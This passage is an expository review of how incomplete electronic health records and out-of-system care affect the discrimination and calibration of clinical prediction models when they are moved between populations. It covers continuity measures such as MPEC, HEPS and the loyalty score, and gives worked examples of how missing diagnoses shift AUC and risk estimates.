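# Transportability of Clinical Prediction Models Across Populations with Differing Data Completeness

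## Clinical prediction models and incomplete health records

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now (a diagnostic model) or will develop one later (a prognostic model). Its inputs, called predictors, include age, past diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Models range from regression equations with a few terms to deep neural networks. Doctors use these models to decide whom to test, treat or refer. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery.

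Many of these models come from data that health systems collect during routine care. An electronic health record (EHR) is one health system's clinical record of a patient, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, and doctors' notes. It usually lacks care that the patient received elsewhere. Claims data, which are insurance billing records, cover insured care from every provider for as long as the patient stays enrolled, but they hold little clinical detail. A claim for a blood test shows that a laboratory ran the test but usually omits the result.

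A clinical prediction model can use only the information that was recorded. A model built on patients with complete records may rank patients less well, or give inaccurate risk estimates, in a clinic with incomplete records, even if the patients themselves are no different. Transportability is how well a model maintains its performance when it is moved to a different setting in this way.

### One patient, three records

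In a hypothetical example, a 70-year-old woman has diabetes, and her doctors want to know her risk of being admitted to hospital for heart failure in the coming year. Her family doctor, hospital and cardiologist use separate record systems.

| What happened | Family doctor's EHR | Hospital's EHR | Cardiologist's EHR | Insurer's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, treated with metformin | Diagnosis, drug, blood sugar values | No entry | No entry | Diagnosis and drug, no values |
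| Heart attack three years ago | No entry | Full admission record | No entry | Admission and diagnosis |
| Ultrasound scan showing a weak heart muscle | No entry | No entry | Scan and measurements | Scan and diagnosis, no measurements |

The same model would receive a different medical history for the woman in each place. Her family doctor's record shows diabetes and no heart disease. The hospital's record shows a heart attack but no diabetes, and the cardiologist's shows a weak heart and no other history. All three scores will probably be too low because each record is missing conditions that raise her risk.

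*Bridging Organizational Divides in Health Care*, a field study of how American clinicians exchange records, describes one organisation whose hospital and outpatient clinics used record systems that did not share data. At other organisations, the emergency department's system could not send data to the hospital's record.

### From a record to predictors and an outcome

An EHR is a long list of dated entries, whereas most models need one row of values per patient. To convert the entries into a row, developers choose an index date, when the model makes its prediction. Entries from a look-back period before that date become predictors, and entries from a follow-up period after it supply the outcome. Hardin and Reps (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times on performance*, used the first prescription of a blood pressure drug as the index date. They coded each condition, drug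 and procedure as 1 if it appeared in the look-back period and 0 if not. They then checked whether an outcome such as stroke appeared between 1 and 365 days after the index date.

The zeros are the weak point in these data because a zero can mean either that a patient does not have a condition or that nobody recorded it. Hardin and Reps explain that the data cannot distinguish the two cases, so they treat both as the absence of the condition. For most diseases this is usually correct, because most patients do not have them. But it leaves no blank cells for the usual missing-data methods to fill in.

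Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, calls the problem "hidden missingness". Clinicians code the diseases they find but seldom those they rule out. A zero, meaning no recorded code, can therefore be a "strong no" based on plenty of information or a "weak no" based on hardly any. Williams studied 79,354 patients with type 2 diabetes at one American healthcare organisation. Shortening the look-back for these same patients from all available history to two years lowered the median number of encounters per patient from 22 to 4. The share with recorded chest pain fell from 22% to 15%, and with depression from 25% to 21%. Hypertension, a chronic condition that doctors code repeatedly, fell proportionally less, from 71% to 67%.

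Outcomes follow the same rule, so a patient with no recorded event is treated as having had none. Williams points out that a single organisation's EHR often cannot distinguish an event that never happened from one that another hospital treated, and that the problem is worst for emergencies that patients survive. If an ambulance takes the woman in the example to a different hospital with heart failure, her usual hospital's dataset will record her as having stayed well, and a model that correctly gave her a high risk will appear to have been wrong.

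### Ranking and calibration

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC or c-statistic) is one of the two performance measures that matter most here. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Suppose a model predicts risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three patients who go on to have the outcome (cases), and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three who do not (non-cases). The case has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a case and a non-case, the exception being 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a model with no ability to rank gives 0.5.

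Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. The crudest check divides the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted risks. The six risks above add up to 3.0 and three patients had the outcome, so the ratio is 1.

A model can have either property without the other. Dividing all six risks by 100 keeps their order, so the AUC is still 0.89, but the expected number of events falls to 0.03 when three occurred. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX. After such a division, even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would be advised against the more extensive operation, yet the AUC would not change. Conversely,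 if all six patients are given a risk of 0.5, the predictions match the observed frequency perfectly because half of the patients have the outcome. But all nine pairs are then ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC drops to 0.5.

Incomplete records can harm both a model's discrimination and its calibration. A missing diagnosis moves a patient down the risk ranking, and missing outcomes make the observed event rate lower than the true rate.

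### Moving a model to other patients

The development population supplied the data for building the model, and the target population is the one in which doctors mean to use it. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, give the example of a cardiovascular model built on adults in Manchester hospitals. Using it in all British hospitals tests what they call generalisability, because the target population contains the development population. Using it on people who visit their family doctor tests transportability in their narrower sense, where the two populations do not overlap. The distinction is less clear with health records because one person can appear in the records of several systems, so the wider sense of transportability, which covers both cases, is more practical.

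A model's performance can change in a new population simply because the patients differ. Case mix is the distribution of patient characteristics and risks in a population, and a specialist hospital's patients are at higher risk than a family doctor's. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that the result of a change in case mix depends on whether the model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. A prognostic model usually predicts a later effect (a heart attack) from its causes (age, cholesterol). If only the mix of causes changes, patients with the same predictor values still have the same risk, so the model stays well calibrated but its AUC changes. A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause (the disease) from its effects (symptoms), and the same kind of change alters its calibration but not its AUC. In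 published validations of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the AUC varied more for prognostic models, though only 11 of the 342 models compared were diagnostic.

The prognostic half of that argument assumes that the same predictor values mean the same thing in both places. This assumption fails under a missingness shift, which is a change in what gets recorded without a change in the patients' health. If more heart attacks go unrecorded in the new setting, the patients with a 0 for "heart attack" will include more people who have had one, and their average risk will be higher than that of patients with a 0 in the development data. The model can then be miscalibrated even if it is prognostic and the case mix is identical.

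Record continuity is the share of a patient's care that a given EHR captures. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing the EHR with insurance claims. The same dataset often includes both high-continuity and low-continuity patients. If a study reports how well prediction works in each group, any difference may reflect the patients' health as well as their records. To measure transportability, researchers must instead build a model on high-continuity patients and test it, unchanged, on low-continuity patients.

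### Why information is missing

The most obvious reason health records are incomplete is that patients also receive care outside the system. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, linked the EHR of one Florida health system to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over. Among patients with type 2 diabetes, the EHR held 38.3% of the encounters that appeared in the claims. Measured against the claims, the EHR captured 78% of patients with hypertension, 34% of those with Alzheimer's disease, and 68% of deaths. A model that relies on hypertension would therefore lose less information in such data than one that relies on dementia.

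A patient may also have been observed for too short a time. Someone who joined a health system six months ago has only six months of history in it, even if the model's look-back period is longer. Statisticians call this left censoring. *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a Danish project to predict diabetes in psychiatric patients, made no prediction when the look-back period started before the data did. The developers worried that a model might otherwise learn patterns that existed only because the dataset had start and end dates. Losing history does not always worsen predictions much. When Hardin and Reps compared look-back periods from 14 days to all available time, for four outcomes in five US databases, the AUC within any one database varied by less than 0.04. However, they shortened the window for all patients at once, and nearly all their results come from patients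 with at least a year of prior observation, so the finding is weak evidence about populations in which some patients have long histories and others almost none.

Informative presence means that the existence of a visit, test or code itself carries information about a patient's health. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, illustrate it with two patients. One has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, and the other has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to measure it. The second patient's missing reading differs from ordinary missing data because no one ever intended to collect it. Developers can use informative presence in their models, and Sisk and colleagues cite work by Agniel and colleagues in which the timing of a laboratory test predicted death better than its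 result. But the signal depends on local habits. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that clinicians order many tests because they suspect an abnormal value, that even specialists in the same field disagree about which tests are relevant, and that a powerful model will learn whichever pattern prevails where it was trained. They suspect that differences of this sort, built into how clinical data arise, cause many transport failures, but they know of no experiment that has measured the share.

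Finally, some people do not seek care. Williams cites estimates that as many as half of all Americans use no health services in a given year. In an EHR, these people look much like those who get care elsewhere. *Use of an Electronic Health Record Algorithm to Identify Persons*, which searched emergency department records for people with HIV who had dropped out of treatment, notes as a limitation that patients who got all their HIV care at outside facilities could appear to be getting none. Claims would separate the two groups if the outside care was insured, but they contain no data on tests or visits that never took place.

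### What counts as a complete record

Because data can be missing for so many reasons, "complete" needs a definition. Weiskopf (2015) sets out four definitions in *Enabling the Reuse of Electronic Health Record Data through Data Quality Assessment*, which first appeared in a 2013 paper with Hripcsak, Swaminathan and Weng. The team applied each definition to about 3.9 million patient records at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital.

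| Definition | A record is complete if it contains | Test at the hospital | Records that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | every observation that clinicians made | at least one visit with a note | 18.5% |
| Breadth | all the types of data that the user needs | birth date, sex, and at least one diagnosis, drug order and laboratory test | 11.4% |
| Density | enough data points over time | at least 15 laboratory results or drug orders, with a discount for uneven spacing | 11.8% |
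| Predictive | enough information to predict the event of interest | a model correctly predicts whether the patient will go 180 days or more without a visit | 8.4% |

Only 26.9% of records met at least one of the four definitions of completeness, and 0.6% met all four. The first figure is low partly because the database went back to 1986, long before the hospital's clinicians routinely kept electronic notes; in the latest year, 98.6% of inpatient visits had one. The small overlap matters more in the long run, because researchers who use different definitions to select "complete" records may end up studying mostly different people. According to *Digital Health Data Quality Issues*, a systematic review, papers tend to discuss completeness as a whole and rarely examine the four definitions separately.

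The fourth definition is the most relevant to prediction but the least convenient, because researchers can apply it only after running a model. All four definitions were also applied to only one hospital's database, so a patient's record could meet every definition and still omit a heart attack treated at another hospital.

### Fragmented care and national registries

That is a substantial possibility in the United States, where patients often see several unconnected providers and most EHRs do not capture care delivered elsewhere (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*). Linking EHRs to claims would fill many of the gaps, but privacy rules, data governance and technical obstacles keep such links uncommon. Patients who use the most care, and so give a risk model the most data, often have scattered records too. *Super fragmented*,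 a study across several states of patients with unusually high hospital use, found that more than half had stays at more than one hospital, and over a fifth went to three or more within a year.

Where a single public payer or a national register covers nearly everyone, researchers can follow a person from one provider to the next. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data for Patients* compares one hospital's EHR with the national insurance database in Taiwan, where people make about 15 visits a year on average, many to local clinics for minor complaints. National data also show how much of a patient's care hospital records can miss. In *Healthcare fragmentation, multimorbidity, potentially inappropriate medication, and mortality*, a Danish nationwide study, 70% of all contacts were with the patient's own family doctor and only 13–17% were with hospitals.

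Even a health system with a single payer may not have a single clinical record. *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, an evidence review, reports that family doctors and hospital doctors in Britain's National Health Service had difficulty getting timely information. A developer with access to a national register may therefore build a model on nearly complete patient histories for a hospital whose system holds only a fraction of that information.

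## Measuring how much of a patient's care a record captures

To measure what fraction of a patient's care a record captures, researchers need a second source that also covers care given elsewhere. In the United States they usually use insurance claims, because providers have a strong financial reason to bill for every visit.

### Counting encounters against claims

Merola, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing an Algorithm for the Identification of Patients with High Data-Continuity*, followed a typical procedure at two Boston-area hospital networks. They linked 98.7% of patients' EHRs to Medicare claims by insurance number, date of birth and sex. They kept people aged 65 or over who had at least one encounter (a visit or hospital stay) in the EHR and at least 365 days of unbroken insurance, since claims miss care during a gap in cover. They then split each patient's follow-up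 into one-year blocks and compared the encounters in the two sources. They left out EHR encounters that had no counterpart in the claims, assuming that nobody had billed for them.

The simplest result is a capture proportion, the share of encounters in the claims that also appear in the EHR. If the claims show ten encounters and the EHR holds three of them, the capture proportion is 30%. Lin, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patients With High Data Completeness*, used a version called the mean proportion of encounters captured (MPEC), which treats outpatient visits and hospital stays separately and averages the two:

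MPEC = (outpatient encounters in EHR ÷ outpatient encounters in claims + inpatient encounters in EHR ÷ inpatient encounters in claims) ÷ 2

Suppose that in the year of her heart attack, the 70-year-old woman from the earlier example had one hospital admission and 12 outpatient visits: eight to her family doctor, three to her cardiologist and one to the hospital's own clinic.

| Record system | Outpatient ratio | Inpatient ratio | MPEC | Share of all 13 encounters |
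|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 8/12 = 67% | 0/1 = 0% | 33% | 62% |
| Hospital | 1/12 = 8% | 1/1 = 100% | 54% | 15% |
| Cardiologist | 3/12 = 25% | 0/1 = 0% | 13% | 23% |

The hospital gets the highest MPEC, although its EHR holds only two of the 13 encounters, because the measure is designed to give admissions more weight. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020) explain in *External Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Patients with High Data-Completeness* that they chose this weighting because hospitals record diagnoses more completely and accurately than outpatient clinics do. It suits a model that relies on major diagnoses such as heart attacks, but is much less suitable for one that relies on repeated blood pressure readings, because the family doctor has most of those.

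MPEC cannot be calculated for a year in which the woman is not admitted to hospital, because the inpatient ratio becomes 0/0. If an analyst counts that ratio as zero, her score is halved, so she gets 35% instead of 70% when her family doctor recorded seven of her ten visits. Most patients have no admissions in any given year. In the Louisiana data that Lee, Tang and colleagues used, patients had an average of 0.04 recorded admissions a year, so at least 96% had none.

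Merola and colleagues simply ignored the inpatient ratio for such patients. The Harmonized Encounter Proportion Score (HEPS), which Lee and colleagues used, extends that solution to every case:

- If the claims show both outpatient and inpatient encounters, HEPS is the average of the two ratios, as in MPEC.
- If they show only outpatient encounters, HEPS is the outpatient ratio.
- If they show only inpatient encounters, HEPS is the inpatient ratio.
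- If they show neither, HEPS is set to −1, a code for "no score possible".

All these measures rely on claims, which Lee and colleagues note can miss care that patients pay for themselves or receive while uninsured. The measures also count a visit for a cold the same as a visit that reveals cancer. For this reason, *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data for Patients*, the Taiwanese study, also reports MPEC without claims from local clinics. A low share of encounters can still include most of the important diagnoses. In the Florida diabetes data described earlier, the EHR missed most encounters but identified most of the patients with hypertension.

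### How much American records capture

Most American EHRs in these studies contain less than a third of the average patient's encounters. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues found a mean MPEC of 27% in a Massachusetts system and 26% in a North Carolina one during patients' first year, and between 21% and 26% in later years. Both systems included a major hospital, smaller hospitals and many clinics, so the low figures do not result from studying a single facility. Fewer than 30% of patients had at least half of their encounters in the EHR.

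Capture also differs between groups of insured patients. In *Comparison of EHR Data‐Completeness in Patients with Different Types of Medical Insurance*, Anand, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a mean capture proportion of 0.30 for Medicare patients in Massachusetts and 0.18 for patients in the same network with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The mean was 0.19 in a third group, which included patients with commercial insurance and came from 11 healthcare organisations in the TriNetX research network. Insurance may not be the cause of these differences, because the Medicare patients were all 65 or over, while the other two groups included adults of any age, and the third group came from different organisations.

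Lee and colleagues' results, published in July 2026, also suggest that the share of care a record captures varies by place. Mean HEPS was 20% among Medicaid patients in OneFlorida+, a research network that combines EHRs from several health systems, and 92% of patients scored below 50%. Among commercially insured patients in Louisiana, the mean was 31%, well above the TriNetX figure. Both averages are somewhat too high because the team excluded patients with no captured encounters during the year.

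### From missing encounters to wrong predictors

Missing encounters matter for a prediction model mainly because of the information lost with them. To measure this loss, researchers identify each patient's conditions and drugs from the EHR alone and again from the EHR and claims together, treating the combined version as the truth. A patient who has diabetes in the combined data but not in the EHR is misclassified.

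One measure of misclassification is the capture rate, which these papers call sensitivity. It is the share of patients with a condition in the combined data who also have it in the EHR. Another is the standardised difference, which compares how common the condition appears to be in the two versions:

Standardised difference = (proportion in EHR alone − proportion in EHR and claims) ÷ pooled standard deviation

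If 15% of patients have diabetes according to the EHR and 25% according to the combined data, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.40. The standardised difference, ignoring the sign, is then 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. Researchers usually average these differences over about 40 conditions and drugs and regard a mean below 0.1 as acceptable.

That benchmark comes from studies that compare treatments, where it indicates that two groups of patients are similar enough. It was not meant to test whether a prediction model has enough information, and it is lenient towards rare conditions. If 2% of patients have a disease and the EHR shows it in only 1%, the standardised difference is about 0.08, so the EHR would pass even though it misses half of the people with the disease.

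Misclassification falls steeply as the EHR captures more of a patient's care. *Out-of-system Care and Recording of Patient Characteristics Critical for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2018) examined 40 variables in 183,739 Medicare patients from two provider networks. Patients with at least 80% of their encounters in the EHR had 11 to 17 times less misclassification than those with under 10%. For one comparison, Lin (2022), in *Data leakage due to care provided outside of the study electronic health record system*, reports average misclassification of 0.05 in the high-capture group and 0.53 in the low-capture group. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in Florida with the Charlson index, which adds up points for serious diseases. Scores based on the EHR alone were too low by an average of 2.24 points among patients with a HEPS below 10% and 0.34 points among those at 80% or more.

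These errors carry over into the risk scores that doctors and researchers calculate from the same data. Jin, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of longitudinal data-completeness of electronic health record data on risk score* *misclassification*, calculated four established scores with and without claims in two EHR systems. They then counted the patients whose EHR-only score was wrong by two or more categories. In the first system, with 204,014 patients, the results were as follows:

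| Score | What it measures | Wrong by two or more categories, low continuity | Wrong by two or more categories, high continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Stroke risk in atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 55% | 16% |
| HAS-BLED | Bleeding risk in atrial fibrillation | 55% | 12% |
| Combined comorbidity score | Overall burden of disease | 37% | 16% |
| Claims-based frailty index | Frailty | 10% | 2% |

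The second system gave similar results. About one in six patients in the high-continuity group still had a badly wrong stroke score, so a high-continuity record can be incomplete. The table shows how far the scores moved, but not how well they then predicted strokes or deaths.

### Estimating continuity without claims

Most hospitals cannot link their EHRs to claims, so Lin, Singer and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates a patient's MPEC from the EHR alone. They trained it on one provider network with linked claims and tested it on another. It uses signs that a patient gets routine care in the system, such as screening tests, vaccinations and repeated visits to one provider. Each sign has a weight, and the sum of the weights is the predicted continuity. The table applies some of the weights from Lin's 2022 slides to two hypothetical women.

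| Sign in the EHR over one year | Weight | Regular patient | Patient with one visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| At least one outpatient or inpatient encounter | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| At least two outpatient encounters | 0.050 | 0.050 | – |
| Same provider three or more times | 0.087 | 0.087 | – |
| General medical examination | 0.078 | 0.078 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.075 | 0.075 | – |
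| Influenza vaccine | 0.102 | 0.102 | – |
| Body mass index recorded | 0.017 | 0.017 | – |
| At least two items of routine care | 0.049 | 0.049 | – |
| At least two drug records | 0.074 | 0.074 | – |
| Only one diagnosis | −0.026 | – | −0.026 |
| At least two diagnoses | 0.037 | 0.037 | – |
| **Predicted continuity** | | **0.650** | **0.055** |

The second woman may get the rest of her care elsewhere, or she may be healthy and have seen a doctor only once all year. In the latter case, the EHR has captured 100% of her encounters, but the algorithm still gives her a very low score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their newer model cannot reliably separate the two situations either. They argue that a sparse record is a poor basis for research in both cases. The distinction matters more for a prediction model, because her blank history is accurate only if she received no care elsewhere.

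In the original study, the 20% of patients with the highest predicted continuity had 3.5 to 5.8 times less misclassification than the rest. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues then tested the Massachusetts algorithm in a North Carolina health system that used a different EHR vendor. It still ranked patients well, with a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and measured MPEC, compared with 0.78 in Massachusetts. The AUC for identifying patients with an MPEC of at least 60% was 0.86 in both states. Re-estimating the weights on North Carolina data barely improved performance.

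The quality of the selected records did not transfer as well. Among the top 20% of patients in North Carolina, the mean standardised difference in the first year was 0.22, more than twice the usual limit, compared with 0.10 in Massachusetts. The mean capture rate for the 40 variables was 60% in North Carolina and 79% in Massachusetts. Most of the discrepancy came from drugs, for which the standardised difference averaged 0.34 in the top tenth of North Carolina patients, compared with 0.09 for conditions. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the sources of drug data may explain this. The North Carolina research database lacked medication reconciliation, in which staff ask patients what they take, including drugs prescribed elsewhere. Two hospitals can therefore capture the same share of encounters but give a model quite different information.

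Merola and colleagues updated the algorithm in 2022 with 264,099 patients, newer diagnosis codes, and extra predictors such as age, sex, race and the number of office visits. The new version reached an AUC of 0.93 in the validation data, but so did the old one on the same patients. The increase from 0.86 must therefore come mostly from something other than the algorithm, perhaps the different patients or the new way of handling people without hospital stays. The update mainly improved calibration. About 26% of the validation patients had a measured capture of at least 0.6. The old algorithm predicted that level for 3.5% of patients and the new one for 15%. Because both underestimate how many patients have well-captured records, Merola and colleagues recommend using the predictions to rank patients, not to estimate the actual capture proportion.

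Simpler methods may do nearly as well. Flory, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Application of a data continuity prediction algorithm*, developed four algorithms and found that one with only five variables matched the more complex ones. When they applied this approach to a study of diabetes drugs, patients with higher continuity had higher recorded rates of hospitalisation for COVID-19, which could mean that their outcomes were captured better or that they were sicker. An even simpler sign of a more complete record is whether the patient has a primary care doctor inside the network. In *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record Data* (2025), a study of people with type 2 diabetes, 56% of patients with such a doctor had recorded obesity, compared with 21% of those without. Earlier research suggests the true figure is about 49%. But even among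 patients with such a doctor, only 5.6% had recorded chronic lung disease, compared with 10–20% in earlier research.

### The loyalty score

Some researchers call patients who keep returning to the same system a "loyalty cohort". *A broadly applicable approach to enrich electronic-health-record cohorts* (2023) turned the idea into a program for i2b2, software that many hospitals use to search their clinical data. According to i2b2's *Algorithm Outline*, the program's loyalty score uses 20 variables from Lin's work, including vaccinations, screening tests and blood sugar tests.

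Sulieman, Jiang and Natarajan (2025), in *Quantifying EHR Continuity in the All of Us Research Program*, adapted the score to a different data format and applied it to 426,438 volunteers in All of Us. This national American research programme collects EHRs from 64 healthcare organisations. To convert the score, they had to correct existing definitions in which the codes for prostate tests, cervical smears and influenza vaccines pointed to general concepts such as a primary care visit.

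The median loyalty score was 0.42 with a one-year look-back and 0.57 with a seven-year look-back. A longer period gives patients more time to have a colonoscopy or a vaccine, so their scores rise even if the EHR captures no larger share of their care. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the record holds half of a patient's encounters, and scores from different look-back periods are not comparable. Fewer organisations also seemed to have poor records when the look-back was longer, with seven having a median score below 0.2 at three years and only two at seven years.

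Sulieman and colleagues had no claims to check against, so they tested whether the score predicted that a patient would have another visit in the following year, a different target from the earlier studies. They reported AUCs of about 0.81. Return visits are only indirect evidence of capture, because a patient can see one specialist every year and get all other care elsewhere. Retraining on the All of Us data left the AUC almost unchanged but reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) from 0.21 to 0.15.

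Where researchers did have claims, the algorithms worked less well in broader populations than in the academic systems where Lin and colleagues developed them. Anand and colleagues tested an existing algorithm and found an AUC of 0.92 for Medicare patients in Massachusetts and 0.89 for Medicaid patients there, but 0.77 across the 11 TriNetX organisations. Lee and colleagues also reached an AUC of 0.77 in Florida, with a machine learning model trained on Florida data. The most useful predictors included the number of outpatient visits and whether the EHR contained a body mass index. When they applied their models unchanged in Louisiana, a version with fewer predictors reached 0.81 and the full version about 0.75, so the extra predictors did not help there. Hospitals need to check all these models against local claims at least once, but the hospitals that most need the models usually cannot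 do so.

### Different meanings of "high continuity"

Researchers have used very different cut-offs to divide patients into high-continuity and low-continuity groups. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, required an MPEC of only 20%. They credit this cut-off to Lin and colleagues, who developed MPEC, but they seem to have confused two different measures. Lin and colleagues selected the top 20% of patients by predicted continuity, and they judged 60% capture necessary for acceptable data.

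| Study | Definition of high continuity | Type of cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| *Out-of-system Care and Recording of Patient Characteristics Critical for Comparative Effectiveness Research* | At least 60% of encounters captured | Measured against claims |
| Lin and colleagues (2020) | Top 20% of patients | Rank by predicted continuity |
| Jin and colleagues | Predicted continuity above 0.3 | Fixed predicted value |
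| Huang and colleagues | MPEC of at least 20% | Measured against claims |
| Anand and colleagues | Top 20% for Medicare; top 50% for Medicaid and TriNetX | Rank by predicted continuity |
| Lee and colleagues | HEPS of at least 30% | Measured against claims |

Jin's cut-off of 0.3 is closer to the others than it appears. It marked the top 20% in the data on which Lin and colleagues trained the original algorithm. That algorithm tended to predict values that were too low, so a predicted 0.3 is not equivalent to a measured HEPS of 30%.

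The gap between 60% and 30% is harder to explain, because both cut-offs are defined as the lowest capture at which the mean standardised difference falls below 0.1. The patients' ages are a more likely reason than the new formula. HEPS gives patients without hospital stays the same score as MPEC or a higher one, which should raise the cut-off, so the formula probably didn't cause the gap. The Florida patients were 47 years old on average, while those in the original study were all 65 or over. Many serious conditions are rarer in younger people, and missing the same share of cases produces a smaller standardised difference when a condition is rare, so a younger group can meet the benchmark with less complete records. Anand and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their Medicaid and TriNetX patients had less of their care captured than the Medicare patients, yet the top 50% met the benchmark,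 compared with only the top 20% in Medicare.

A further drawback of a cut-off based on rank is that it always labels the same share of patients as high-continuity, even in a hospital where nearly everyone's record is poor. The top 20% in North Carolina had more than twice the misclassification of the top 20% in Massachusetts. Merola and colleagues add that the right share depends on the purpose, and that a study needing to capture more than 70% of patients with a condition may have to use only the top 10%.

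A patient with 35% of her encounters in the EHR would thus count as high-continuity under Lee's and Huang's definitions but not under the 60% rule. Huang's high-continuity group can include people whose EHR is missing almost four-fifths of their encounters, so a model trained on that group has learned from records that other researchers would call incomplete.

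## How missing records change the AUC and calibration

To see how missing records affect a prediction model, suppose that 1,000 patients use a hospital and 100 of them will be hospitalized for heart failure in the coming year. Those 100 are the cases, and the other 900 are the non-cases. The model has a single yes/no predictor, diabetes, which 60% of cases and 20% of non-cases have.

If every record is complete, 60 cases and 180 non-cases have a diabetes code. The risk of heart failure among those 240 patients is 60/240, or 25%. Among the 760 patients without a code, it is 40/760, or 5.3%. A model built on these records therefore makes only two predictions, 25% and 5.3%.

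### Missing diagnoses and the AUC

In 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs of a case and a non-case, only the case has a diabetes code and so gets the higher score. In another 44% of pairs, both patients have a code or neither does, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. If p₁ is the proportion of cases with a code and p₀ the proportion of non-cases with one, the general formula is:

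AUC = p₁(1 − p₀) + ½[p₁p₀ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₀)] = ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2

Now suppose that some diagnoses are missing and the capture rate is c. If c is the same for cases and non-cases, and nobody has a false code, the proportions with a code shrink to cp₁ and cp₀:

AUC = ½ + c(p₁ − p₀)/2

The AUC is 0.66 at a capture rate of 80% and 0.55 at 25%, which is only slightly better than chance. The patients and the strength of the link between diabetes and heart failure are the same at both rates.

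In real data, capture rates vary widely between conditions. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among people whose results were in the disease range, 81% had a record of diabetes, 68% had one of chronic kidney disease, and 38% had one of anaemia. These capture rates are approximate, because one abnormal result does not establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to code a borderline value.

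### Missing diagnoses and predicted risks

The next table applies the model built on complete records to the same 1,000 patients at three capture rates.

| Capture rate | Patients with a code (cases) | True risk with a code | Patients without a code (cases) | True risk without a code | Observed ÷ expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 (60) | 25% | 760 (40) | 5.3% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 192 (48) | 25% | 808 (52) | 6.4% | 1.10 |
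| 25% | 60 (15) | 25% | 940 (85) | 9.0% | 1.55 |

In every row, everyone with a diabetes code has diabetes, but the meaning of a missing code changes with the capture rate. At a capture rate of 25%, the 940 patients without a code include 760 who don't have diabetes, with a risk of 5.3%, and 180 who do, with a risk of 25%. The average risk across all 940 is 9.0%, but the model still predicts 5.3% for each of them. If doctors offered a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 8%, none of the 180 patients with uncoded diabetes would be offered it.

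Developers rarely have complete records, so it is more realistic to compare good records with poor ones. A model built at 80% capture gives patients without a code a risk of 6.4%. Applied to a population with 25% capture, it would predict about 75 events when 100 occur. The error reverses if the target population has better records. A model built at 25% capture and applied to complete records would predict about 129 events instead of 100, because many patients without a code in its development data had diabetes.

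The example assumes that diagnoses are missing at random, but doctors are more likely to record severe disease. Jeong and colleagues followed people whose blood tests showed anaemia but whose records didn't mention it. Within five years, 54% of those with the lowest haemoglobin had a recorded diagnosis or treatment, compared with 23% of those just below the threshold. If severe diabetes carries a higher risk of heart failure and is recorded more often, patients with a code will have a risk above 25%, and the model will underestimate their risk too. The AUC will fall by less than the formula implies, because the missing diagnoses carry less risk.

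### Lost information and mismatched weights

Refitting the model, which means re-estimating its weights on the new data, restores calibration but not the AUC. At 25% capture, a refitted model predicts 25% for patients with a code and 9.0% for those without, and its AUC is still 0.55. Refitting corrects the mismatch between the old weights and the new records, but no choice of weights can recover the lost information about which of the 940 patients have diabetes.

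Refitting cannot improve the ranking when the model has only one yes/no predictor, but it can when there are several predictors and only some lose information. Suppose the model also uses age over 75, which is never missing and applies to 60% of cases and 25% of non-cases. For simplicity, assume that age and diabetes are unrelated among cases and among non-cases.

| Patient | True risk, complete records | True risk, 25% capture |
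|---|---|---|
| Over 75, diabetes code | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 75 or under, diabetes code | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Over 75, no code | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| 75 or under, no code | 2.9% | 5.0% |

With complete records, the younger patients with diabetes are at higher risk than the older patients without it. At 25% capture, the older patients without a diabetes code are at higher risk than the younger patients with one, because many of the older patients have diabetes that wasn't recorded. The original model still ranks the younger group higher.

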